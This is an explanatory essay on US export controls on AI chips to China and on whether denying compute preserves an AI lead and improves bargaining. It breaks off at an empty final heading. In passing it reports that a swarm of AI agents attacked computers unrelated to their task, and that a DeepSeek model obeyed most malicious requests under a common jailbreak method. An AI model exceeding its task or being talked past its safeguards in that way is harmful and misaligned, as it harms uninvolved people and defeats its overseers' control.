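# Does denying a rival computing power preserve a national AI lead and strengthen later bargaining?

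## What compute is and how the United States has restricted it

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the specialised chips used to build and run artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make those chips. The policy treats computing power, or "compute", as an ingredient of AI that a government can count, locate and withhold. Two administrations have tightened and loosened the restrictions several times. Officials have variously said that the restrictions are meant to hold back China's military, to keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI, and to give the United States something to trade in negotiations.

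### What the chips do

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called weights. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, a program measures the error, and the weights are adjusted slightly to reduce it. This repeats across trillions of words. Almost all of the work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does many thousands. A single chip would still take too long, so developers link tens of thousands together, and the speed of the links matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. The essay also reports forecasts that a single leading model will require millions of chips by 2030.

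CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from another Washington think tank, describes two uses of compute besides training. Researchers need chips for experiments, which are many smaller runs to find out which designs and training methods work, so compute helps produce better ideas as well as bigger models. Developers also need chips to run a finished model for its users, which the field calls inference. Inference depends more on fast memory than on calculating speed, so a chip can be poor for training and still very good for inference. This difference has shaped several American rules.

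Chips vary greatly in processing power, so a simple count of them is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts usually convert counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. US regulators use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

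### Who makes them

The supply chain is long, and at several points only one, two or three companies in the world can do the work.

| Step | What it involves | Leading firms | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Laying out the circuits with specialised software | Nvidia, AMD, Google (United States) | Huawei |
| Fabrication | Printing the circuits onto silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), ahead of Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) | SMIC |
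| Lithography machines | Projecting the circuit pattern with light | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE |
| Other chipmaking tools | Depositing, etching and inspecting layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeding data to the processor fast enough | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | CXMT |

Lithography is probably the hardest step to copy. The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the lines a machine can draw. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet light (DUV). The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. These make the light by firing lasers at droplets of tin in a vacuum. According to CSIS, less than 1% of the source's energy reaches the wafer, and the early machines cost more than $100 million each. The Dutch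 government has not licensed the sale of EUV machines to China.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has partly worked around this limit by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine, so that several coarse patterns combine into a finer one. In 2022 it used this method to reach the 7-nanometre class of chip, which was further than experts had thought possible. Every additional exposure takes time and adds another chance of a fault, so each working chip costs more.

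High-bandwidth memory is a less well-known bottleneck. It consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor, which would otherwise be idle much of the time while data arrived. A country that could make processors but could not make or buy this memory would still struggle to produce competitive AI chips.

Much of this chain lies outside the United States. Washington regulates it partly through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology or software, including practically every advanced chip from Taiwan. It has also relied on the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls on machines made in their countries.

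### The rules from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the original rules on 7 October 2022. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists licence requirements for advanced chips, chipmaking tools and goods going into Chinese supercomputers. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese plants make advanced chips. BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for tools going to advanced Chinese-owned plants, meaning it would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave it strong reason not to.

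The 2022 rules defined a restricted chip partly by the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but otherwise resembled the chips it could no longer sell. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, the processing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* also describes an extension of the licensing rules to 43 countries, aimed at shipments through third parties. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies have also needed licences since then.

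Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the limits. It had much less raw power but fast memory, which made it weak for training but well suited to inference. In December 2024, BIS's next package restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to its blacklist. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports that the stated goal was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for AI.

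### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In its last week, the Biden administration published a far broader scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with generous terms for 18 close partners, quotas for most other countries and continued refusal for China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the framework. The older controls on China stayed in force.

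The administration reversed its policy on the H20 faster. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which in effect stopped sales. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the White House had assured it of licences. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written that summer, calls this a break with the Biden policy of holding China's access at a fixed level, and a move towards a "sliding scale", with the United States selling better chips as China's own improve.

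President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger Nvidia chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets the terms. For chips below 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed, BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

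The 25% charge works as an import duty. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, but the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States and requires testing there, so a chip bound for China must first enter the United States. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that a presidential proclamation imposes the duty on chips that pass through on their way abroad. Little trade has resulted, as Beijing discouraged purchases and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling the H200 to China.

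None of these rules clearly covered remote access, where a Chinese company rents time on chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service its regulations did not cover. Data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* links these countries' sudden rise among the top importers of AI chips to Chinese demand.

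A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this trade. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes its main parts. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives companies with Chinese parents access to more than 12 million TPP in total, whether at one site or across several linked ones. They now also need licences, with some exceptions, to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The rule also formally abolished the diffusion framework.

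The threshold is low, at about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Leading models train on clusters more than a hundred times larger. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a significant scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Its legal footing is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it lacked that power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

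Congress may now limit the president's room to change course again. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains three measures on chips:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, which Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes, would have let Congress block individual licences.
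- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips after they leave the country.
- The Match Act would have the administration negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then impose American controls on foreign toolmakers. A late change lets companies such as ASML go on servicing restricted machines in China if they obtain US permission.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last of the congressional leaders who had to approve the measures agreed to include them in the final bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill. Bills of this kind have become law every year for half a century, but their chip provisions are less certain to survive. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed at the same stage.

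### Three aims that pull apart

The 2022 press release is almost entirely about weapons, military planning and surveillance. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, described his task as keeping sensitive technology from China's armed forces and security services. Within a week, at a briefing summarised by Arnold & Porter (2022), the bureau also tied the rules to the wish of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. By October 2023, a lawyers' commentary, Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, described American leadership in AI as the bureau's main concern.

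Bargaining became a purpose of the controls later, and its role is less clear. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, which are meant to contain China's chip and AI industries, from "transactional" ones, which are meant to be traded away. The 2025 controls on chip-design software were transactional, since the United States imposed them before a round of trade talks and later withdrew them. The H20 ban is harder to classify because officials called it a bargaining chip only when they were lifting it, which is weak evidence of its original purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such exchange.

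These aims call for different rules. A military programme may need only a modest number of chips, so a control meant to hinder one has to stop small shipments and identify the final user. A general lead depends on each country's total computing power. It can survive some smuggling, and a volume cap like the one on the H200 makes sense for protecting it, though that cap would still let China receive one chip for every two that American customers get. Bargaining requires a willingness to sell, whereas strict denial means withholding a good whatever the rival offers. Leverage is the ability to obtain a concession by offering or threatening to change what the other side receives, so a government that will never sell the chips cannot trade them for a concession. If it does sell them, it gives up some of the lead that withholding them was supposed to protect.

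### From restriction to better terms

Supporters of denial can answer that difficulty by saying the chips need not be for sale, because the lead itself will improve America's position later. Their argument depends on three separate claims: restriction produces a compute gap, the gap produces an AI lead, and the lead produces better terms in a negotiation. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

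Restrictions may not produce much of a gap if Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy them from Huawei. They may even narrow the gap eventually if they make China's chip industry grow faster than it otherwise would, an effect known as indigenous acceleration.

A gap in compute may not produce an AI lead, meaning the number of months by which one country's best models reach a given level of ability before the other's. CNAS expects it to, and argues that the advantage compounds because more compute allows more experiments, which yield better methods. It also reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves about every eight months, which helps the country that is behind. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also helps that country. CSIS argues that national compute totals may mislead, because China needs only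 enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up.

Whether an AI lead brings better bargaining terms has received the least attention. CNAS writes that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use. This applies mainly to third countries, which want American chips and may accept conditions to get them. China, by contrast, can withhold rare earths in return. If its government fears falling further behind, it might concede more, or it might decide that any agreement would only lock in its inferiority.

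## The case for denial, then negotiation from strength

Supporters of denial would withhold chips until the United States has a large and secure lead. They would then use that lead either to negotiate AI limits with China or to slow down without waiting for China to agree.

The case for a large lead was first made without any proposal for a deal. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, delivered three weeks before the October 2022 rules, Sullivan (2022) rejected the older "sliding scale", under which the United States tried only to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He argued instead for the largest possible lead in technologies on which many others depend. He also concluded from the sanctions on Russia that export controls can wear an adversary down over time as well as deny it particular goods. He did not discuss negotiating with China in the speech.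 Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent a conflict. As he described it, this approach did not involve trading the lead for anything.

People from the AI industry added the idea of negotiating from strength. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States and its allies build a decisive lead and then offer China a deal. The fullest current version comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contrasts a future in which American models lead Chinese ones by 12 to 24 months with one in which they lead by only a few months. It calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September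 2026), Amodei called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

No single text sets out the whole argument, but put together it runs roughly like this:

1. Compute is the most important ingredient of advanced AI that the United States can control.
2. Strict controls can keep China's compute far below America's for several years.
3. A large gap in compute produces an AI lead, which grows as AI systems take over the work of building their successors.
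4. A Chinese lead, or even a close race, would be dangerous.
5. China will accept limits on its own AI only if it expects to do worse without an agreement.
6. The further behind China expects to be, the worse it expects to do without an agreement.
7. Once the United States has a large lead, it will spend some of it on safety or on a deal.

The conclusion is that Washington should withhold chips now and negotiate later. The last premise is easy to overlook, and none of the other premises supports it.

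### Why a large lead might be within reach

Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and presented Sullivan's strategy at Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly and called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic acknowledges that China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but Washington has little control over those.

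Anthropic's paper cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese models are nevertheless only several months behind, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if the United States stopped these practices. Tighter chip controls would also hinder distillation, since a laboratory needs a certain amount of compute to learn much from another model's outputs.

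Anthropic's explanation is plausible but hard to test. The small gap between the models could also mean that compute matters less than Anthropic believes, and defenders of the controls can always blame the loopholes. The November 2026 rule on remote access may help settle the question. If it works as intended and Chinese models still keep pace through 2027, the explanation will look much weaker.

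### Why a Chinese lead would be dangerous

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's two reasons to fear a Chinese lead: Chinese developers would run safety risks that American companies are working to prevent, and China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic adds that AI could do the surveillance and policing for which authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people. The company also worries that a close race would put pressure on developers on both sides to skip safety tests, and that governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

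American developers may be more careful about safety than Chinese ones but still not careful enough. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government test found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But Amodei argues for slowing down partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, and he acknowledges milder incidents at Anthropic.

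Bauschard disputes the military argument because a better model does not give a country factories, minerals or trained units. One country could have the best models while its rival has the best robots. The danger depends on what a particular system can do to the other side's defences, and the length of a lead in months is a poor guide to that.

### Three uses for a lead

Supporters claim that a lead would give the United States room to slow down, better terms from China, and the power to set rules for other countries. A lead big enough to secure one of these benefits may not secure another.

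Of the benefits of a lead, room to slow down is the easiest to quantify. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. If the lead is L months, China continues at its usual speed, and the United States slows to a fraction s of its own, China draws level after L/(1 − s) months. With a lead of about seven months, close to most current estimates, the United States could stop completely for seven months or run at half speed for fourteen. To delay the critical point by one or two years, it would need a lead of one or two years, which is Anthropic's target. The United States can use such a lead only once, and must have it when models are about to become dangerous.

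The formula assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's, which is probably wrong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and methods, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not. If American companies held new models back for six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy, and the real gap might stay the same or widen. Limiting the compute or methods that American companies use would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. On this view, the United States could already slow down somewhat without an agreement or a much larger lead.

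The United States will get better terms from China only if its lead looks permanent, or at least long-lasting. Anthropic expects a commanding advantage to give the United States leverage over China on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but does not say how large an advantage each would require. China's expectations probably matter more than the present gap. If its leaders expect to catch up in a year, they can stall for a year, so a small lead that is clearly growing may give the United States more leverage than a large one that is shrinking. The lead must also last beyond the signing of any agreement, because otherwise China could abandon the agreement once it caught up.

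Setting rules for other countries depends less on having the best model than on being their supplier. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American companies release models in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set norms. The paper also says better models alone are not enough. In its unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are slightly worse but cheaper, customers can run them on their own machines, and Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across the poorer parts of the world. A government that already depends on Chinese equipment may not care that an American model is a year ahead. To shape the rules, the United States would have to supply other countries cheaply and in quantity for many years.

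The three benefits also conflict. Slowing down uses up the lead that is supposed to impress China, and safety testing delays the quick releases needed to win foreign customers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible, since chip controls are supposed to slow China as well and the lead depends on the difference between the two countries' speeds. But Amodei's plan needs the controls to work well, because if they have little effect on China, each month of caution reduces the American lead.

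### Why China might agree to a pause

The argument for a mutual pause depends on what China can expect without an agreement. If China had about as much compute as the United States, it could reasonably hope to win the race and would have little reason to stop. If it expected to lose, a pause would at least keep it from falling further behind.

Supporters argue that Washington should not sell China the chips before negotiating, because doing so would improve China's chances in the race and remove its main reason to accept a pause. They compare this to arms control, where a country gives up weapons as part of a treaty, not beforehand in the hope of getting one. They add that the controls have already done most of their diplomatic damage and that lifting them would not win back the lost trust.

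One difficulty is that a pause would keep China in second place, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that makes this permanent. Another is that fear of losing may not persuade China to stop. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which includes a case where the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. In the model, the way out of that situation is for the country behind to take the danger of losing control of AI more seriously, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If that is right, showing Beijing evidence of dangerous behaviour by AI systems might do more to bring about a pause than withholding chips. The article criticises Amodei for giving this idea one sentence and chips three paragraphs.

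Amodei promises less than a mutual pause. His September essay lists four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, modeled on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. A bioweapons ban would benefit both countries whoever was ahead, so a lead should matter mainly for the more ambitious levels, about which Amodei has been least hopeful. He had earlier written that he could not see how anyone would convince authoritarian countries to stop. In a second essay, in November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because such countries might get there first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this to mean a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone, and complains that Amodei has not said whether he would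 want one that included everybody.

### Whether the leader would ever slow down

The United States might also get its lead and keep racing instead of negotiating. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured suggested that more was always better. Qian argues that measuring the gap does little to reassure people, because anyone afraid of losing can point instead to China's electricity supply or its engineers, even though neither would change much at the frontier during a slowdown. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*), but someone could still say that every month counts if the lead were 18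 months.

In the favourable scenario in Anthropic's 2028 paper, the American lead has reached 12 to 24 months and is still growing. The scenario does not mention a slowdown, so the paper does not support the argument here.

Amodei's better answer is to start before the lead is large. He says his steps need not happen strictly in order, and Anthropic has already committed to the first, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In his November essay, he asks Congress for safety legislation and the three chip measures now in the defence bill. According to thezvi, he also argues there that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Laws and outside evaluators could make a slowdown depend less on how secure the country's leaders feel. But if the present lead is large enough to start now, there is less reason to insist on a much larger one first.

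The current US government is not persuaded that it should slow AI development. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. With a larger lead, the United States would lose less by slowing down, but nobody has yet shown that it would be more likely to do so.

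### The companies' own interests

Anthropic stands to gain from much of what it recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation would protect the models it sells. It also wants the government to promote American AI abroad. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the rivalry with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) welcomes Amodei's warnings about a commercial race to the bottom but notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, as saying that the American companies wanted to slow China's advance and keep investors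 enthusiastic.

These interests are a good reason to check Anthropic's claims against other evidence, particularly the claim that loopholes explain why Chinese models are so close, but they do not make the claims false. Anthropic has given up some business for its position by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Sullivan, who had no model to sell, also wanted the largest possible lead. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, so it has just as direct an interest in the opposite policy.

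## The case for supplying or trading access

A government can only threaten to cut off what it is supplying. Critics of strict denial use this point to argue for two policies. Nvidia and its allies in the Trump administration wanted to keep selling China slightly outdated chips so that Chinese companies would continue to depend on them. Others would have Washington grant or withdraw access to chips according to what China does in return.

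People outside the chip industry reason the same way. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, applies the argument to trade as a whole in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, arguing that a China that needed nothing from the American economy would have less to lose by invading Taiwan. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal columnist Holman Jenkins applied it to chips, and worried that the United States cannot threaten to stop shipments it is not making. The blog post *Chips and an AI End Game* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) replied that a country that never carries out such threats has no leverage to lose.

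A country can threaten to cut off chips only if it is supplying them, but a country that is withholding chips still has leverage because it can offer to sell them. Either way, a successful bargain gives China chips and the United States its concession. During the talks, a rival that already has the supply is using it to build AI, but it has also built businesses around that supply, so losing it would hurt more than never having had it.

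The harm a cut-off would do depends on what the supplier provides. Chips that China has already bought keep working for years, so a cut-off only slows the growth of its stock. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) notes that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 rules. A supplier of rented computing power, however, can end access the same day. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that foreign data centres supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute before the November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*, Hong Kong's main index of technology shares fell 13% in the two weeks around that rule, led by Alibaba, which had been renting from Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors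 evidently thought that losing access would hurt China.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling. David Sacks and Howard Lutnick made similar arguments inside the administration, and Lutnick defended selling the H20 by saying it was only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

The argument depends heavily on software. Most AI developers write their programs with Nvidia's tools, which work only on Nvidia's chips, so a company that moves to Huawei has to adapt and retest a lot of code. The longer Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, the harder it is for them to leave. Each Nvidia sale also takes a customer from Huawei, which needs the money and users to find the faults in its products. The chips on offer are a generation or more old, so American developers still have better ones.

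These arguments are less persuasive because Beijing can let in just enough foreign chips to cover what Huawei can't make. When Trump approved H200 exports, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Chinese government had signalled it would force customers to keep using Huawei's products, with foreign ones filling the gaps. Huawei would then lose no customers, and the imports would add to China's compute. Carnegie also points out that China's drive for self-sufficiency is much older than the American chip controls, so lifting the controls would not remove the motive.

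Alan Estevez, who ran the controls under Biden, thinks dependence would be temporary at best. Selling China the American "stack", the chips and the software that runs on them, "just puts a foundation for the Chinese stack", he says in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026). American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* lists solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications as industries the United States lost to China after making similar bets. The comparison is loose, because a buyer learns much less from a finished chip than from a factory or a joint venture. Still, China's early reliance on foreign suppliers did not last in any of those industries.

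Bloomberg Intelligence estimated Nvidia's potential H200 sales to China at $10 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *White House AI Czar Sounds Alarm on Nvidia*. Nvidia also feared relying on a few very large customers, which pushed it towards China and smaller cloud companies in Asia, according to ChinaTalk. Huang resigned at the board's request after leaks about a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, which American officials were investigating for supplying compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export control bureau.

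Nvidia's commercial motive does not refute the argument, but it would make the leverage harder to use. The government gains leverage from the sales only if it is prepared to stop them, while Nvidia profits for as long as they continue and would lobby hard against stopping. A seller with $10 billion a year to lose may depend on the trade as much as the buyer does.

### How Beijing responded to the H20 and H200

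Beijing came close to testing the dependence argument when it discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips. According to RANE (2025), Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China, in return for licences. Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy them. The Cyberspace Administration of China had done so more than once by late September, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Huang said in October that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from about 95% to effectively zero, though the American bans had caused much of the fall.

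The H200 was a far better chip, but Beijing treated it much the same way. Within two days of Trump's announcement, FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities would limit purchases of the chips and leave them out of subsidy programmes. That month, Sacks said China was rejecting them.

Phillips-Robins and Tan cite reports that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s. By May 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each, or roughly 750,000 in all, but no chips had arrived. Beijing had told the companies to pause their orders and steered them towards Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon. Some local governments were also subsidising data centres that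 switched to Chinese chips.

American conditions contributed to the delay. A Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* describes a "tangle of requirements on both sides", including an American demand that buyers prove their security procedures were adequate. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* reports Chinese worries that Nvidia could track its hardware and Beijing's intention to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

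The orders suggest that Chinese companies preferred Nvidia. But their government was willing to overrule them, and the dependence argument works only if the companies' preferences restrain the government. In GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Ian Bremmer makes the related objection that China was already dependent on American chips, as the smuggling showed, and was still spending heavily on its own industry.

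Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, saw China's refusal of Nvidia's H20 chips as a negotiating tactic. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), he said that China could not come close to meeting its own demand for chips and was probably holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. China did not get the Blackwells, but the American offer improved from the H20 to the H200 within five months, so Beijing may have thought the refusal worked.

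China also gave up less than it seemed to by refusing the H200, since Chinese companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* defends that arrangement as a better version of the dependence policy. It argues that offshore data centres drew Chinese business away from domestic chipmakers and gave the United States a chance to monitor what passed through them. Now that Washington is restricting the rentals, another Chinese refusal of the H200 would be much stronger evidence that Beijing puts self-sufficiency first.

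### Limiting total compute

Phillips-Robins and Tan, both of the Carnegie Endowment, assume the administration wants to export chips and ask how it could do so without losing the lead. They think keeping China a fixed distance behind the best American chip is the wrong target. Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so a chip 18 months behind the American frontier will be further and further ahead of anything made in China. The H200 already has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. Buyers can also compensate for older chips' lower quality by using more of them, and many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s.

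Phillips-Robins and Tan propose two limits. The United States would sell only chips about as good as those China already makes in commercial quantities, so Nvidia could compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers the benefit of American progress. It would also cap the number sold to preserve a chosen ratio of American to Chinese compute. They estimate that the ratio is now between 9 and 12 to 1 and suggest aiming for 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, prefers a stricter version in which sales stop whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

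The number of chips that the United States could sell is U/r − C, where U is American compute, r is the target ratio, and C is the compute China would have without the sales. Suppose that by the end of next year the United States will have 15 million H100-equivalents and China, left to itself, 1.4 million. (These are round numbers chosen for illustration. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processing power and differs mainly in memory.)

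| Target ratio | China's permitted total | Chips the US could sell | Sales as a share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1.5 million | 100,000 | 7% |
| 9 to 1 | 1.67 million | 270,000 | 16% |
| 8 to 1 | 1.88 million | 475,000 | 25% |
| 5 to 1 | 3 million | 1.6 million | 53% |

Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the January 2026 cap could allow the sale of as many as 2 million H200s to China. That would lower the ratio in this example to 4.4.

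The permitted sales are a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either number can change them a lot. If China's own supply turned out to be 300,000 higher than expected, the right number of exports at 9 to 1 would be zero, and selling 270,000 anyway would lower the ratio to 7.6. Errors of that size are quite likely. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Moolenaar proposes that intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year, but Phillips-Robins and Tan object that a bad estimate would then determine a full year of orders, and that the chips would stay in use long after the estimate was corrected.

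The last column of the table shows that a larger American lead makes the threat to cut off sales weaker. At a compute ratio of 9 to 1, China would eventually lose about a sixth of its compute if the United States cut off sales. To put half of China's compute at risk, the United States would have to let the ratio fall to about 5 to 1.

Rhodium Group's projections show a similar trade-off. In one scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers, access that would at least be easy to switch off. In the other, Washington ends the H200 licences and enforces tight controls on smuggling and remote access.

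| Compute ratio in 2030 | Regulated renting | Tight controls |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip production grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| China's chip production grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Supplying China therefore shrinks the American lead a lot if Chinese chipmakers struggle, and much less if they succeed. But if they succeed, China will also care less about losing the supply.

### Access as a bargaining tool

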